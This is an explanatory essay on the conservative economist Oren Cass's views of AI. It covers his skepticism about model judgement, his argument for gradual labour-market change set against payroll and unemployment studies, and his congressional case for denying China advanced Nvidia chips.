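# Oren Cass on AI policy: his newsletter, op-eds, testimony and interviews

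## Who is Oren Cass, and how powerful does he think AI is?

Oren Cass is an American conservative who writes about economic policy and, since about 2024, about artificial intelligence (AI). He is the founder and chief economist of American Compass, a Washington think tank that argues markets should serve family, community and industry. Many of his views on AI follow from his earlier disagreement with free-market economics.

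According to *Oren Cass*, from the Sun Valley Writers' Conference, Cass worked at the management consultancy Bain & Company from 2005 to 2015. During that time he also earned a law degree at Harvard and served as domestic policy director of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. He then spent four years as a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, another think tank, and in 2018 published *The Once and Future Worker*, a book about renewing work in America. He now writes opinion pieces for the Financial Times and The New York Times. He also writes a newsletter, Understanding America, which he describes in *Welcome to Understanding America* as a guide through the chaos that follows when an economic dogma fails.

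Cass began to question free trade while working on the Romney campaign. In *Oren Cass* (2026), a podcast interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he recalls preparing the standard Republican briefing on trade. Romney said it was fine but asked what they were going to do about China. Cass looked for an answer and found the economics profession's thinking on free trade surprisingly thin. He came to believe that conservatism suffers from a "chronic case of market fundamentalism", as American Compass quotes him, by which he means the belief that unregulated markets reliably produce the best results.

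Cass instead starts by asking what markets are for. He told Bateman that economists treat consumption as their whole purpose, so the ideal outcome is the most consumption for the least work. Cass thinks people also want a vocation, a family they can support and the chance to stay where they grew up, and that a country needs some industries more than others, whatever their output is worth in dollars. He has applied this view mostly to trade, where he supports tariffs. Some on the right dispute that it is conservative. The Washington Examiner's *What Oren Cass's new essay gets wrong about the economy* places his economics closer to the far left.

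### The chatbot's tariff plan

Cass made one of his early arguments about the limits of AI in a newsletter titled *Please Don't Send Me (or Anyone) ChatGPT's Policy Ideas*, which is on American Compass's site. He wrote it in response to an email asking him to comment on a policy proposal that an AI model had developed. He refers to o1 as OpenAI's latest model, so the piece dates from the last months of 2024.

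The plan required the government to calculate market distortions industry by industry and country by country, set tariffs accordingly, and pay out all the revenue as subsidies. Cass picks out a passage in the model's plan about adjusting the tariffs for shipping costs. The adjustment was meant to show that the policy was even-handed, so that Chinese citizens and businesses might accept as legitimate a tariff that cancelled only China's artificial advantages. Cass finds this absurd, because people still mind an economic injury when the formula behind it is fair, and the Chinese government would have good reason to retaliate either way. He thinks the plan imitates technical rigour but shows no grasp of political economy, meaning how interests and power shape what governments do. He adds that his own experiments with chatbots always run into the same shortcoming.

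Cass favours tariffs himself, so his complaint is about the reasoning, not the policy. The two arguments for tariffs he gave Bateman don't depend on the Chinese public finding the formula fair. The first is that tariffs favour domestic supply in the American market, which encourages foreign producers to set up in the United States. The second is that they give Washington leverage. Countries with large trade surpluses have little reason to change while the American market stays open to them, but they have a reason to bargain once a barrier becomes the new default.

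Cass then moves from the tariff plan to AI's abilities in general. OpenAI was advertising o1's results in science, coding and maths, which Cass sums up as doing maths and writing code. He calls that cool and allows that it might prove a bigger leap than the computer. But he writes that the people who expect machines to replace human judgement across the board have a very good track record of misunderstanding what human judgement is.

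One emailed plan and some private trials are thin evidence for that conclusion. Cass also misread one piece of his evidence. He quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "excels at STEM" and nearly matches o1 on two tests of maths and programming. The quote compares the model with o1 because it describes o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version that OpenAI had tuned for that kind of work, so its narrowness is weak evidence about the full model.

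Cass's own account of economists raises a deeper difficulty. He reminded Bateman that Paul Krugman, a leading trade economist, once wanted undergraduates to learn that trade deficits correct themselves, a view Krugman has since admitted was naive. If trained economists can also produce rigorous-looking work that ignores how governments behave, this fault does not distinguish machines from people. I think the argument still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that a high score on problems with checkable answers is weak evidence of ability on problems where success depends on how other people will react.

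### "Deeply underwhelmed"

Cass set out his general view in another newsletter on the American Compass site, *Is It Interesting to Say That AI Isn't That Interesting?* He calls OpenAI's o3 model new, which dates the piece between December 2024, when the company announced o3, and April 2025, when it released the model. He warns that AI is not his area of expertise and that his thoughts are still developing, but says he is "deeply underwhelmed".

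Cass still grants that chatbots improve on search engines in some contexts and summarise text well. He accepts that the most advanced models approach the level of the best humans on some tasks in maths, science and programming, and that AI could transform industries, speed up scientific discovery and give criminals and hostile states new weapons. But he is not persuaded that all this amounts to an unprecedented break with the past.

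He classes AI as a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy and changes many kinds of work. His examples are electricity, the internal combustion engine, the computer and the Internet. Such technologies take time because nobody knows at first what they are best for. In Cass, Clark and colleagues' *What AI Might Mean for Workers*, a 2025 discussion that Cass chaired, the labour-market analyst Matt Sigelman points out that few people at the start of the Internet era imagined using it to book travel or buy groceries. Cass likewise expects people to discover AI's best uses slowly. He thinks deployment will take years and the full impact will arrive over decades.

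He also argues that any one general purpose technology eventually stops yielding progress, and that another has to take over or the economy stagnates. He sees AI as the technology that could take over now. In his account, machines have replaced virtually all the work that humans did before the industrial revolution, and modern prosperity is the result. AI could therefore be enormously important and still continue the same pattern.

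Cass's thesis is harder to refute than the word "underwhelmed" suggests, because he still expects AI to matter as much as electricity did. He disagrees with the enthusiasts about whether electricity is the right comparison, and here the arguments in his two newsletters depend on each other. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work and left the thinking to people. If a machine could do most of the thinking too, people would have much less work to move on to, and history would be a poor guide. Cass can set that possibility aside only if he is right that skill at maths and code falls well short of judgement. His point about slow deployment does not depend on that premise.

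The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar position in "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay that Thompson (2026) discusses in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They too class AI with electricity, the car and the Internet, and disagree with both those who expect it to end work and those who expect it to end human life.

Cass's argument about schools is different because it would hold even if the models improved a great deal. After a workshop at OpenAI where the economist Tyler Cowen praised AI as the greatest education innovation ever, Cass replied in American Compass's *Is Our Children Learning?* that teaching people like Cowen was never the problem. He argues that struggling pupils lack engagement, confidence and a relationship with a teacher, and that a more powerful model supplies none of these. He adds that schools have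 spent billions on education technology over thirty years with nothing to show for it. That precedent is the weak part of his argument, because disappointing software is only indirect evidence about a tutor that can hold a conversation.

### Disagreement at American Compass

Cass's colleague Abigail Ball, the executive director of American Compass, disagrees with him and answered him in a piece called *Here's Why Oren Is Wrong About AI*. She makes her own case in a New York Post op-ed from July 2025, written after Microsoft announced 9,000 layoffs. Ball cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said that AI was writing up to 30% of the company's code, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who said it was doing up to half of his company's work. She sees these announcements as a preview of work across America. She grants that AI company leaders deserve some scepticism, since snake oil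 salesmen project confidence too. The same caution applies to Nadella and Benioff, who both sell AI products. Still, Ball looks at what companies were already doing, while Cass relies mainly on the history of other technologies.

Brad Littlejohn, the think tank's director of programs and education, goes further. In *The challenge is a lot bigger than they think*, he ranks AI at least on a par with the harnessing of nuclear energy. That precedent is very different from electricity, because nuclear weapons transformed relations between the great powers within a few years, long before nuclear power stations had much effect on the economy.

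Cass also discussed AI with Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration who is now at Stanford, in the American Compass podcast episode *What the AI Debate Gets Wrong with Colin Kahl*. They talked about what is happening with AI and whether "winning" a technology race with China is a sensible goal. The episode's reading list includes Cass's newsletter and Ball's reply. The choice of guest makes sense because Cass, despite his doubts about the models, treats the computing power behind them as a strategic resource.

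Cass debated Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in American Compass's *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?* Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that pursuing superhuman AI will end in human extinction. Cass took the sceptic's role and pressed them on whether safeguards could work and how society should weigh the downsides of stopping against the consequences of continuing.

### How the view has held up

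In the Bateman and Cass interview of 6 February 2026, Cass repeated his position almost unchanged. He called AI a general purpose technology and said that such technologies "diffuse very slowly", which he thought AI was already doing. He added that one can be "quite agnostic" about the technology itself, because its effects depend on the conditions into which a society introduces it. His forecast of gradual change in jobs therefore depends less on any estimate of what the models can do.

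He still kept asking about AI models' abilities. In American Compass's podcast episode *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter* (17 April 2026), he spoke with the president of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Later that year he led a panel on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI. According to American Compass, the panel discussed how far AI can exhibit human characteristics. Cass had explained in the o3 newsletter that he rarely wrote about AI because it was having little effect on the economy or politics, but by 2026 it was one of his regular subjects.

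New mathematical results are weak evidence against Cass's view, because he had already conceded that models were nearing the top human level in parts of maths, and others can check a proof, however famous the problem. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out a programming job over many steps, are a harder case for him. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) describes how, in the last days of 2025, technology commentators on X began to say that artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that match or exceed humans at most economically valuable tasks, had arrived. They were responding to a series of updates to Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, which could now complete complex tasks far more reliably and with far less supervision.

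Almost any work that people do at a computer can be done through code, which weakens the objection Cass could make that this is still writing code. That is why the commentators saw a better programming tool as something more general. "It does math and writes code" is also a poor description of agents' ability to complete long tasks on their own. METR's main measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take such a person a day or more. To do that, an agent has to decide what to try first, notice that an approach is failing and switch to another without being prompted.

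Research is even closer to what Cass means by judgement, because scientists have no answer key for which experiments are worth running. Painter and Cass discussed what will happen as AI systems contribute even more to their own development, and the leading laboratories already give their models a growing share of that research. None of this tests whether a model can predict how Beijing would respond to a tariff. Agents get constant feedback when they write software, because a program runs or fails, and trade policy offers nothing comparable. The evidence therefore weakens Cass's broad claim about judgement more than his original complaint about political economy. But that complaint is based on trials with chatbots from 2024, which are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

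His claim about speed has held up better, though that depends on what one measures. In *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* (2025), his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said that ChatGPT had nearly 100 million users by January 2023, two months after its release. He called it the fastest-adopted consumer technology in history. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Cass in the 2025 discussion that AI seemed to have reached in two years the level of adoption the Internet reached in five. He attributed this to AI being delivered over networks and phones that people already have.

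Those figures count users, while Cass's claim is about economic effects. Having a chatbot on one's phone is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around it. Clark made much the same point in the discussion with Cass and colleagues, saying that change across a whole industry takes "a long, long time" because firms have to rethink how they spend on technology. In Clark's account, they do so only under a very determined leader or once workers who grew up with the new tools are senior enough to decide.

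But Clark also said that trying out new software costs a firm far less than refitting a plant with robots, which is a reason to doubt the comparison with electricity. Factories that switched to electric power had to buy motors and often rearrange the whole building before they saw much benefit. An office that adopts an AI agent already owns the computers, so at least one of the old causes of delay is much weaker this time.

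## What does Cass expect AI to do to workers and communities?

Cass thinks AI's effects depend on the society around it. He bases this view on a general account of technology and work, set out in *Two Cheers for Automation*, a 2025 essay for American Compass. Technology, as he defines it, lets the same amount of labour produce more output. Whether the extra output leads to higher wages, higher profits or layoffs depends, he argues, on economic and political conditions, especially workers' bargaining power.

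### The widget factory

Cass explains this with an imaginary device, the Worker Augmentation Module (WAM), which halves the time needed to make a widget. A factory that used to need two full shifts to make 10,000 widgets a day now needs one. The owner can cut the second shift, or keep both and make 20,000.

The WAM could be a robotic arm, a phone app that puts the steps in a better order, or a 30-minute training exercise before work, and the productivity gain would be the same. People call the robotic arm automation and expect half the workers to lose their jobs, but nobody complains that training destroys jobs. Cass adds that the outcome also depends on what the device costs, who builds it, and how the firm divides the savings between wages and profits.

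The example includes little about customers, but the factory can keep both shifts busy only if it sells twice as many widgets. Suppose wages make up half the cost of a widget and the WAM is free. Halving the labour per widget then cuts the total cost by a quarter, so buyers would have to double their purchases when the price fell by about 25%. Demand for most products is unlikely to rise that much. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand responds.

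Cass answers that Americans' demand for goods is nearly insatiable and that cheap imports have been meeting it. An American widget factory could win back some of those sales. The argument applies less well to an accounts department, which has a limited number of invoices to process.

### Who gained from earlier machines

Early in the Industrial Revolution, productivity rose enormously while working people's height and life expectancy fell. Cass takes one case from Carl Benedikt Frey's book *The Technology Trap*. New textile machines required less strength, so mill owners took on children, who came to make up half the workforce. Many were pauper apprentices, far from their families and often unpaid. The industry moved to steam power and larger machines, which gave adults better jobs, only after labour laws restricted child labour, so in this case regulation sped up technological change.

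In 1914 Henry Ford doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day. Cass writes that he did so partly so that they could afford the cars they built, but a more pressing reason was that men kept quitting the assembly line. The second reason supports Cass's argument better, since it shows workers gaining from a new technology because they could quit. Cass says that in the mid-20th century, when unions were strongest, manufacturing output grew even faster than productivity, so wages and employment rose together.

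Cass sees the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 1800s, the same way. In his reading, they had used such machines for years and were often the most skilled at it. They wanted fair wages and better conditions, and breaking machines was their only way to press for them.

These cases support the claim that one technology can have very different results, but they also suggest that improvement can take decades. Someone who entered a mill as a child in 1800 might have grown old before conditions improved.

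Cass thinks America's present problem is too little automation. In a newsletter on productivity, he calls the usual story that machines have been destroying factory jobs "exactly backward". Manufacturing productivity has fallen over the past decade, construction productivity has been falling for fifty years, and Germany, Japan and Korea use robots at far higher rates than America does. Only 40% of American jobs in 2023 were secure by American Compass's definition, which requires pay above $40,000, benefits, and predictable hours and earnings.

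Cass uses white-collar work as a counterexample. Lawyers, financial firms and programmers adopted computers most widely, and employment in those fields grew rapidly. He adds in brackets that AI might change this, which is a large concession because chatbots are most useful in these jobs.

### Four reasons to expect gradual change

Cass gives four reasons why technologies that look transformative change the labour market so slowly. One is that people think a new invention is more powerful than the old ones they take for granted. He cites the economic historian Robert Gordon, who showed that American output per person has never grown faster than 2.5% a year for an extended period. Another is that new technology is hard to install. Fifty years after Thomas Edison first lit a bulb from a generator, fewer than one in ten American farms had electricity. The example favours his argument, though,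 because running wires out to farms was expensive, and most homes in towns and cities had electricity by then.

He also argues that a job is a bundle of tasks and that machines can usually take over only some of them, so the worker stays and gets more done. He adds that technology creates new work within old jobs. Someone still has to unload a self-driving truck and stock the shelves. Cass imagines a driver who splits the day between overseeing a fleet from a control centre and unloading trucks nearby, earns far more than before, and is home for dinner every evening.

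James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute also uses trucking as an example in *What Robot Trucks Tells About the Future of AI and Jobs* (2026). He says forecasts of mass displacement that ignore such bottlenecks deserve "extreme skepticism". But one person who oversees a fleet replaces several drivers so, as with the widgets, the number of jobs falls unless companies ship much more freight.

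### The arithmetic

Satya Nadella of Microsoft has proposed 10% annual economic growth as the test of whether AI has surpassed human abilities. Cass replies that almost nobody expects such growth. He prefers Tyler Cowen's suggestion that AI might add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth. Cass calculates, correctly, that output per worker doubles in 47 years at 1.5% annual productivity growth and in 39 years at 1.8%.

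He then supposes that AI "destroys" half of all jobs in 25 years, meaning that half of today's workers could produce everything that all of them produce now. Output per worker would have to double in that time, so (1 + g)^25 = 2, and g is 2.8% a year, which is also correct. Cass understates his own point by calling such a disruption unprecedented, because American productivity grew at close to that rate in the 25 years after the Second World War, a period he considers good for workers. By the same measure, even ordinary growth of 1.5% a year would destroy 31% of today's jobs in 25 years.

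The calculation averages over a whole economy and a long time, so a modest result is compatible with sudden losses. Suppose an occupation employs 1% of American workers, about 1.6 million people. If AI let employers halve that number in two years without losing output, about 800,000 people would lose their jobs. If their work was of average value, national output per worker would rise by roughly 0.5%, or a quarter of a percentage point a year. That is the bottom of Cowen's range, which Cass calls "hardly transformative". The figure would be the same if all 800,000 people lived in a few dozen towns, where the job losses would also hurt shops and schools.

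Molly Kinder, a researcher on AI and work, says in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that concentrated losses would be politically and economically explosive even if most jobs survived, and that this messy period could last for decades. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who doubts that AI will do much for productivity, still thinks 10% job displacement is likely within ten years. Slow growth can therefore coexist with painful job losses, and Cass's arithmetic rules out only the most extreme forecasts.

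### Exposed jobs and young workers

Cass wrote in 2025 that "assuming that AI is having no effect on anything" came closest to an accurate prediction. Productivity in mid-2025 was exactly what the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in early 2020, long before ChatGPT.

On jobs, Cass relied on *AI and Jobs*, a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) for the Economic Innovation Group. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of each job's work AI can do. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. They also found that exposed workers had not begun to leave the labour force or change occupation more often. Other measures of exposure gave broadly similar results, although two showed unemployment rising 0.2 to 0.3 points more among exposed workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag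 warn that exposed workers are better educated and better paid, which could by itself explain a difference.

Cass also cites a finding that weakens this one. The Federal Reserve economists Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr compared forecasts of automatable jobs from ten years ago with today's, and found that they matched neither each other nor what happened. If the forecasts are unreliable, economists who rank occupations by exposure may find no effect because their rankings are wrong.

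The result of this comparison has also changed with newer data. Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal repeated it with data into 2026 in *What is really happening to jobs?*, for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers were still doing no worse than others, but the gap in their favour had shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08.

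Cass also cites the first version of the *Canaries* study, from August 2025, as a sign that AI was reducing entry-level hiring in software. *Canaries*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses payroll records from the company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. The first version reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after adjusting for changes at each firm.

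Their August 2026 revision uses a simpler comparison. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of that age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the economists see no widespread displacement. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so the problem extends beyond the software sector, where Cass placed it.

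Unemployment figures can easily miss this. A graduate who can't find software work and takes a job in a shop counts as employed in a less exposed occupation. In *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, Brookings adds that the national survey behind Eckhardt and Goldschlag's figures is much smaller than ADP's records, which makes narrow age groups hard to study.

Cass attributes graduates' troubles to the failings of higher education and says they began at least five years ago. Some evidence is compatible with this explanation. The gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and the two groups of jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022,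 months before ChatGPT came out. With further controls, the decline in entry-level jobs becomes notable only in 2024.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that interest rates do not explain well a fall concentrated among beginners, and the employment gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. But in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say they cannot yet establish how much of the gap AI caused. Anthropic's researchers similarly found in March 2026 no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but suggestive evidence of slower hiring of young workers.

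Cass was therefore right about total employment but too quick to dismiss what was happening to beginners. His point about bundles of tasks may help explain it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes best for knowledge that people learn from books and written procedures, and less well for what they learn through practice. Much of a new recruit's work relies on the first kind of knowledge, so less of the job is left once a machine can do that work.

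### The programmers

Cass treats programming as the hardest case for his view because AI seemed to have the greatest potential to replace people there. He noted in 2025 that employment in software publishing and computer system design was less than 2% below its 2022 high and 15% above its level five years earlier. Such totals can't refute a finding about 22-year-olds, but they show that the occupation had not collapsed. SIEPR reports that coding jobs were still growing in 2026, though more slowly, and that job ads for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year.

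He also cited METR's experiment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to save time, but they took about 20% longer when they could use it.

That result is now out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but reported in a February 2026 update that it could not trust the data, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and declined to take part. Their absence probably makes the tools look less useful than they are. METR concluded that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, though the experiment was very weak evidence of how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*,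 calculated a 6% speedup across the sample.

People who use the tools report much larger gains. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, and the median gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how badly the programmers in the first experiment had judged their own speed. Cass can no longer use METR's work to argue that AI slows programmers down, but his widget factory example implies that programmers could become faster without their number falling.

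### Is AI like the China shock?

In the Bateman and Cass interview of February 2026, Cass rejected a comparison between AI and the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports from about 2000 that closed American factories and left many towns with nothing to replace them. He said AI spreads slowly, and that technology does not work by "just shutting things down overnight".

Cass attributes the harm of the China shock partly to its speed and partly to unbalanced trade. If China had bought as much as it sold, he told Bateman, Americans would still have suffered serious dislocation but would have gained as many new opportunities as they lost. When an American firm adopts AI, the output and income can stay in the country, but they may not stay in the same town, and Cass cares about place as well as income.

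He had sounded less certain in 2025. Chairing the American Compass discussion with Jack Clark and Matt Sigelman, he said that globalisation had shown how devastating change can be for people who cannot adapt quickly, and asked whether the same might apply to AI. Clark, who had just compared AI's spread favourably with the Internet's, replied that AI was also moving "in every direction at once". He said that AI companies cannot steer it into chosen industries because customers can adapt a general tool to almost any task, and that coding changed first because the work is valuable and firms can use the output immediately.

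Clark also offered a way to tell which kind of economy is coming. The economy stays fairly normal if a dollar spent on AI brings in $5 of revenue with many people still involved, but everything changes if that dollar brings in $100 with almost nobody involved, as many AI researchers expect.

David Autor, one of the economists who documented the China shock, agrees with Clark about how fast people have taken up AI tools. In an interview quoted by Conversable Economist (2026), he said that at least half of workers use AI in their jobs, some without their employer's knowledge. Companies have moved more slowly. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20% of firms used AI and only 5% reported any effect on employment, with job gains as common as losses. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, describes a Fed paper which concluded that AI had played little or no part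 in the recent upturn in American productivity growth.

So far, this looks more like the slow diffusion Cass describes than a second China shock. But a fall in hiring is easier to overlook than a factory closure, because the people who miss out never had the jobs. The gap for young workers grew by four percentage points in eleven months, which is fast for a labour market.

Sigelman worries about what happens to people once they are displaced. He told Cass that AI imitates human tasks more directly than the Internet did and could displace far more workers. Even the Internet hurt particular occupations. The number of travel agents fell by 70% between 2000 and 2020, though it has since partly recovered. Sigelman expects AI to automate routine professional work while the supply of graduates keeps rising, which would hold down graduates' pay. Those who lose their jobs need what he calls a "lifeboat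 job", which is often a step down, and people get stuck there.

### Blue-collar and knowledge workers

Cass told Bateman that AI looks "a lot better" for the typical blue-collar worker than for a high-end knowledge worker. Sigelman says an ageing population and limited immigration will keep manual workers scarce and support their wages. Clark gives the example of gardening, where a chatbot can give good advice but someone still has to move the soil. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, told Cass in an American Compass interview that lawyers, doctors and accountants would be "the hardest hit", and that people who once looked down on manual workers might end up working beside them.

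The payroll data fit this only in part, because workers' experience has mattered at least as much as whether their jobs are white-collar. Experienced professionals, whom "high-end" usually describes, have kept their jobs. The losses have fallen on beginners, including young customer service representatives, whose work isn't high-end.

Blue-collar workers could also be affected indirectly, if graduates who cannot find office work compete with them for other jobs. Some manual jobs also face automation. Cass uses truck driving as his example of a job that technology will improve, but O'Brien's union, which represents many truck drivers, has been outspoken about its concerns over autonomous vehicles.

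## Why does Cass want to deny China advanced AI chips?

Cass expects AI to change American jobs slowly, but he still wants Congress to stop American companies from selling advanced AI chips to China. He has argued this in a Washington Post op-ed, in letters to senators and before a House committee. This position puts him at odds with a president whose tariffs he defends.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200

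In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, responded with the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. According to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025, then reversed it a few months later. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, according to CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* reports that his terms limited sales to approved customers and gave the United States a 25% cut.

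Cass told Congress that the administration deserved credit for prohibiting even the H20 but had "inexplicably reversed course" over the H200. He didn't mention that it had already dropped the H20 ban, so the H200 decision was its second reversal in a year.

### The testimony of January 2026

Cass opened his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026 by saying that advanced computing power is essential to the AI era and that America should deny it to its adversaries. He then admitted that he had copied this message word for word from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

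Cass argues that AI models increasingly rely on inference, the computation a model performs each time it carries out a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A country with more and better chips can therefore put more AI to work in its factories or armed forces. He said a country's total computing power was quickly becoming "a key determinant" of its economic and military capability.

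He then argued that America has a decisive lead. The United States and its allies control the design of the best chips and the machines that make them, which puts American chips at least a generation ahead. He said America has a fivefold advantage in total capacity. When members asked whether a ban might push China to develop better chips itself, he replied that Huawei might make "a couple hundred thousand" comparable chips a year while America could make millions, according to Medill on the Hill.

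American Compass gives figures that support him. It cites an estimate that Huawei made about 650,000 of its more advanced 910C chips in 2025, and a forecast that it will make only 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026 because of a memory shortage. American output in 2025 was equivalent to about 18 million 910Cs, or 28 times as much. But most of these American chips are made in Taiwan, so the lead also depends on China not taking control of Taiwan.

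Cass also argued that chips are scarce. Nvidia had repeatedly said it was sold out, and manufacturers were short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and of capacity to package the two together. Making chips for China would therefore leave fewer for American buyers. This argument has grown stronger since he made it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip production had become a limit on new AI computing capacity, and that manufacturers need years to expand.

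Scarcity also weakens the companies' complaint about lost revenue, because a firm with more orders than chips loses little by turning some customers away. This argument would no longer apply if supply caught up with demand, but Cass would still want to keep the chips from China.

He ended by asking Congress to act, since he thinks elected representatives rather than companies should set national policy. He called the AI OVERWATCH Act an important step because it would make officials explain their licensing decisions and answer for them.

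### How much of the lead comes from export controls?

In his op-ed on American Compass's site, *Trump's reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder*, Cass writes that since October 2022 the American share of AI computing power has risen from 51% to 74%, while China's has fallen from 33% to 14%. This is the fivefold lead from his testimony (74 / 14 = 5.3), up from about one and a half times in 2022 (51 / 33). American Compass uses nearly the same current shares, 75% and 14%, from the research group Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, which do not include every chip in a country. Other estimates are higher, such as the tenfold lead in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

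Cass writes that the data show the strategy is working. But Astral Codex Ten points out that American companies were also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, a boom with no Chinese equivalent. America would probably have pulled ahead somewhat even without controls.

Cass's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much the controls widened America's lead over China in computing power. The rest of the world's share fell from 16% in 2022 to 12% later, so America outgrew countries that faced much lighter restrictions or none. If China had only kept pace with those countries, the American lead would have grown from 1.5 times to about three times. The rest of the increase, from three times to five, is specific to China, and the controls are the most obvious cause. The controls could have mattered more than this, because Chinese companies might have invested faster than the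 rest of the world if they could have bought any chip they wanted. Those companies ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025 alone.

David Feith, a former National Security Council official, credited the controls "in significant part" in testimony to Congress in June 2026. Feith has campaigned for the same restrictions as Cass, but his wording fits the figures better than the op-ed does. Cass's own testimony, in which he said only that the controls "helped", also fits them better.

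### The case for selling

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued for selling as many chips as possible. Miller reported in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* (2025) that Sacks and his colleagues wanted to hold back Huawei by keeping Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips.

There is a serious argument for letting Nvidia sell to China. Developers write AI software for a particular maker's chips and find it hard to switch. While Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they keep building on its technology, and Huawei gets less of the income and experience it needs to improve. A ban would leave Huawei with the whole Chinese market, and it could use the proceeds to compete with Nvidia elsewhere. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* concludes that cutting China off from American chips would weaken American leadership. The Washington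 Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) argues that America's lead in AI depends on whether other countries keep building on its technology. Sales to China would also give Nvidia more money for research.

Cass told the committee that the industry's arguments ranged "from contradictory to nonsensical". He said companies sometimes claim that American technology can become permanently dominant in China, and sometimes that China is catching up so fast that they may as well profit while they can. But Sacks's version of the argument is consistent, since sales could slow a rival that is already catching up. Cass is more convincing when he argues that chip companies don't need Chinese sales to fund research, since they are already among the most profitable in the world and investors are eager to give them more money.

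American Compass answers the argument about dependence more directly. It argues that China's leaders want their own chips for strategic reasons, so they will keep paying to develop them no matter how many Nvidia sells, and China will use American chips until its own are ready. The think tank also points to solar panels, batteries and telecoms equipment, industries China came to dominate after acquiring foreign technology and building up its own companies. Those precedents apply better to chipmaking machines than to finished chips, because a company cannot learn to manufacture a chip just by owning one.

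China's behaviour has mostly supported this answer. American Compass cites an August 2025 report that the Chinese government had told companies to halt their Nvidia orders. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) said of the H200 deal that China "doesn't even want them". A Washington Times opinion piece from May 2026 said restrictions on both sides were still blocking Nvidia's sales. A government that turns away chips its companies want is hardly addicted to them. But this also makes the H200 decision less dangerous than Cass feared, since Nvidia can't sell chips that China won't let in. According to the National Interest article, the deal was unlikely to change China's computing power fundamentally.

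### How closely do Chinese models trail?

By late 2026 Chinese models were closer to American ones than a fivefold lead in compute might suggest. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months.

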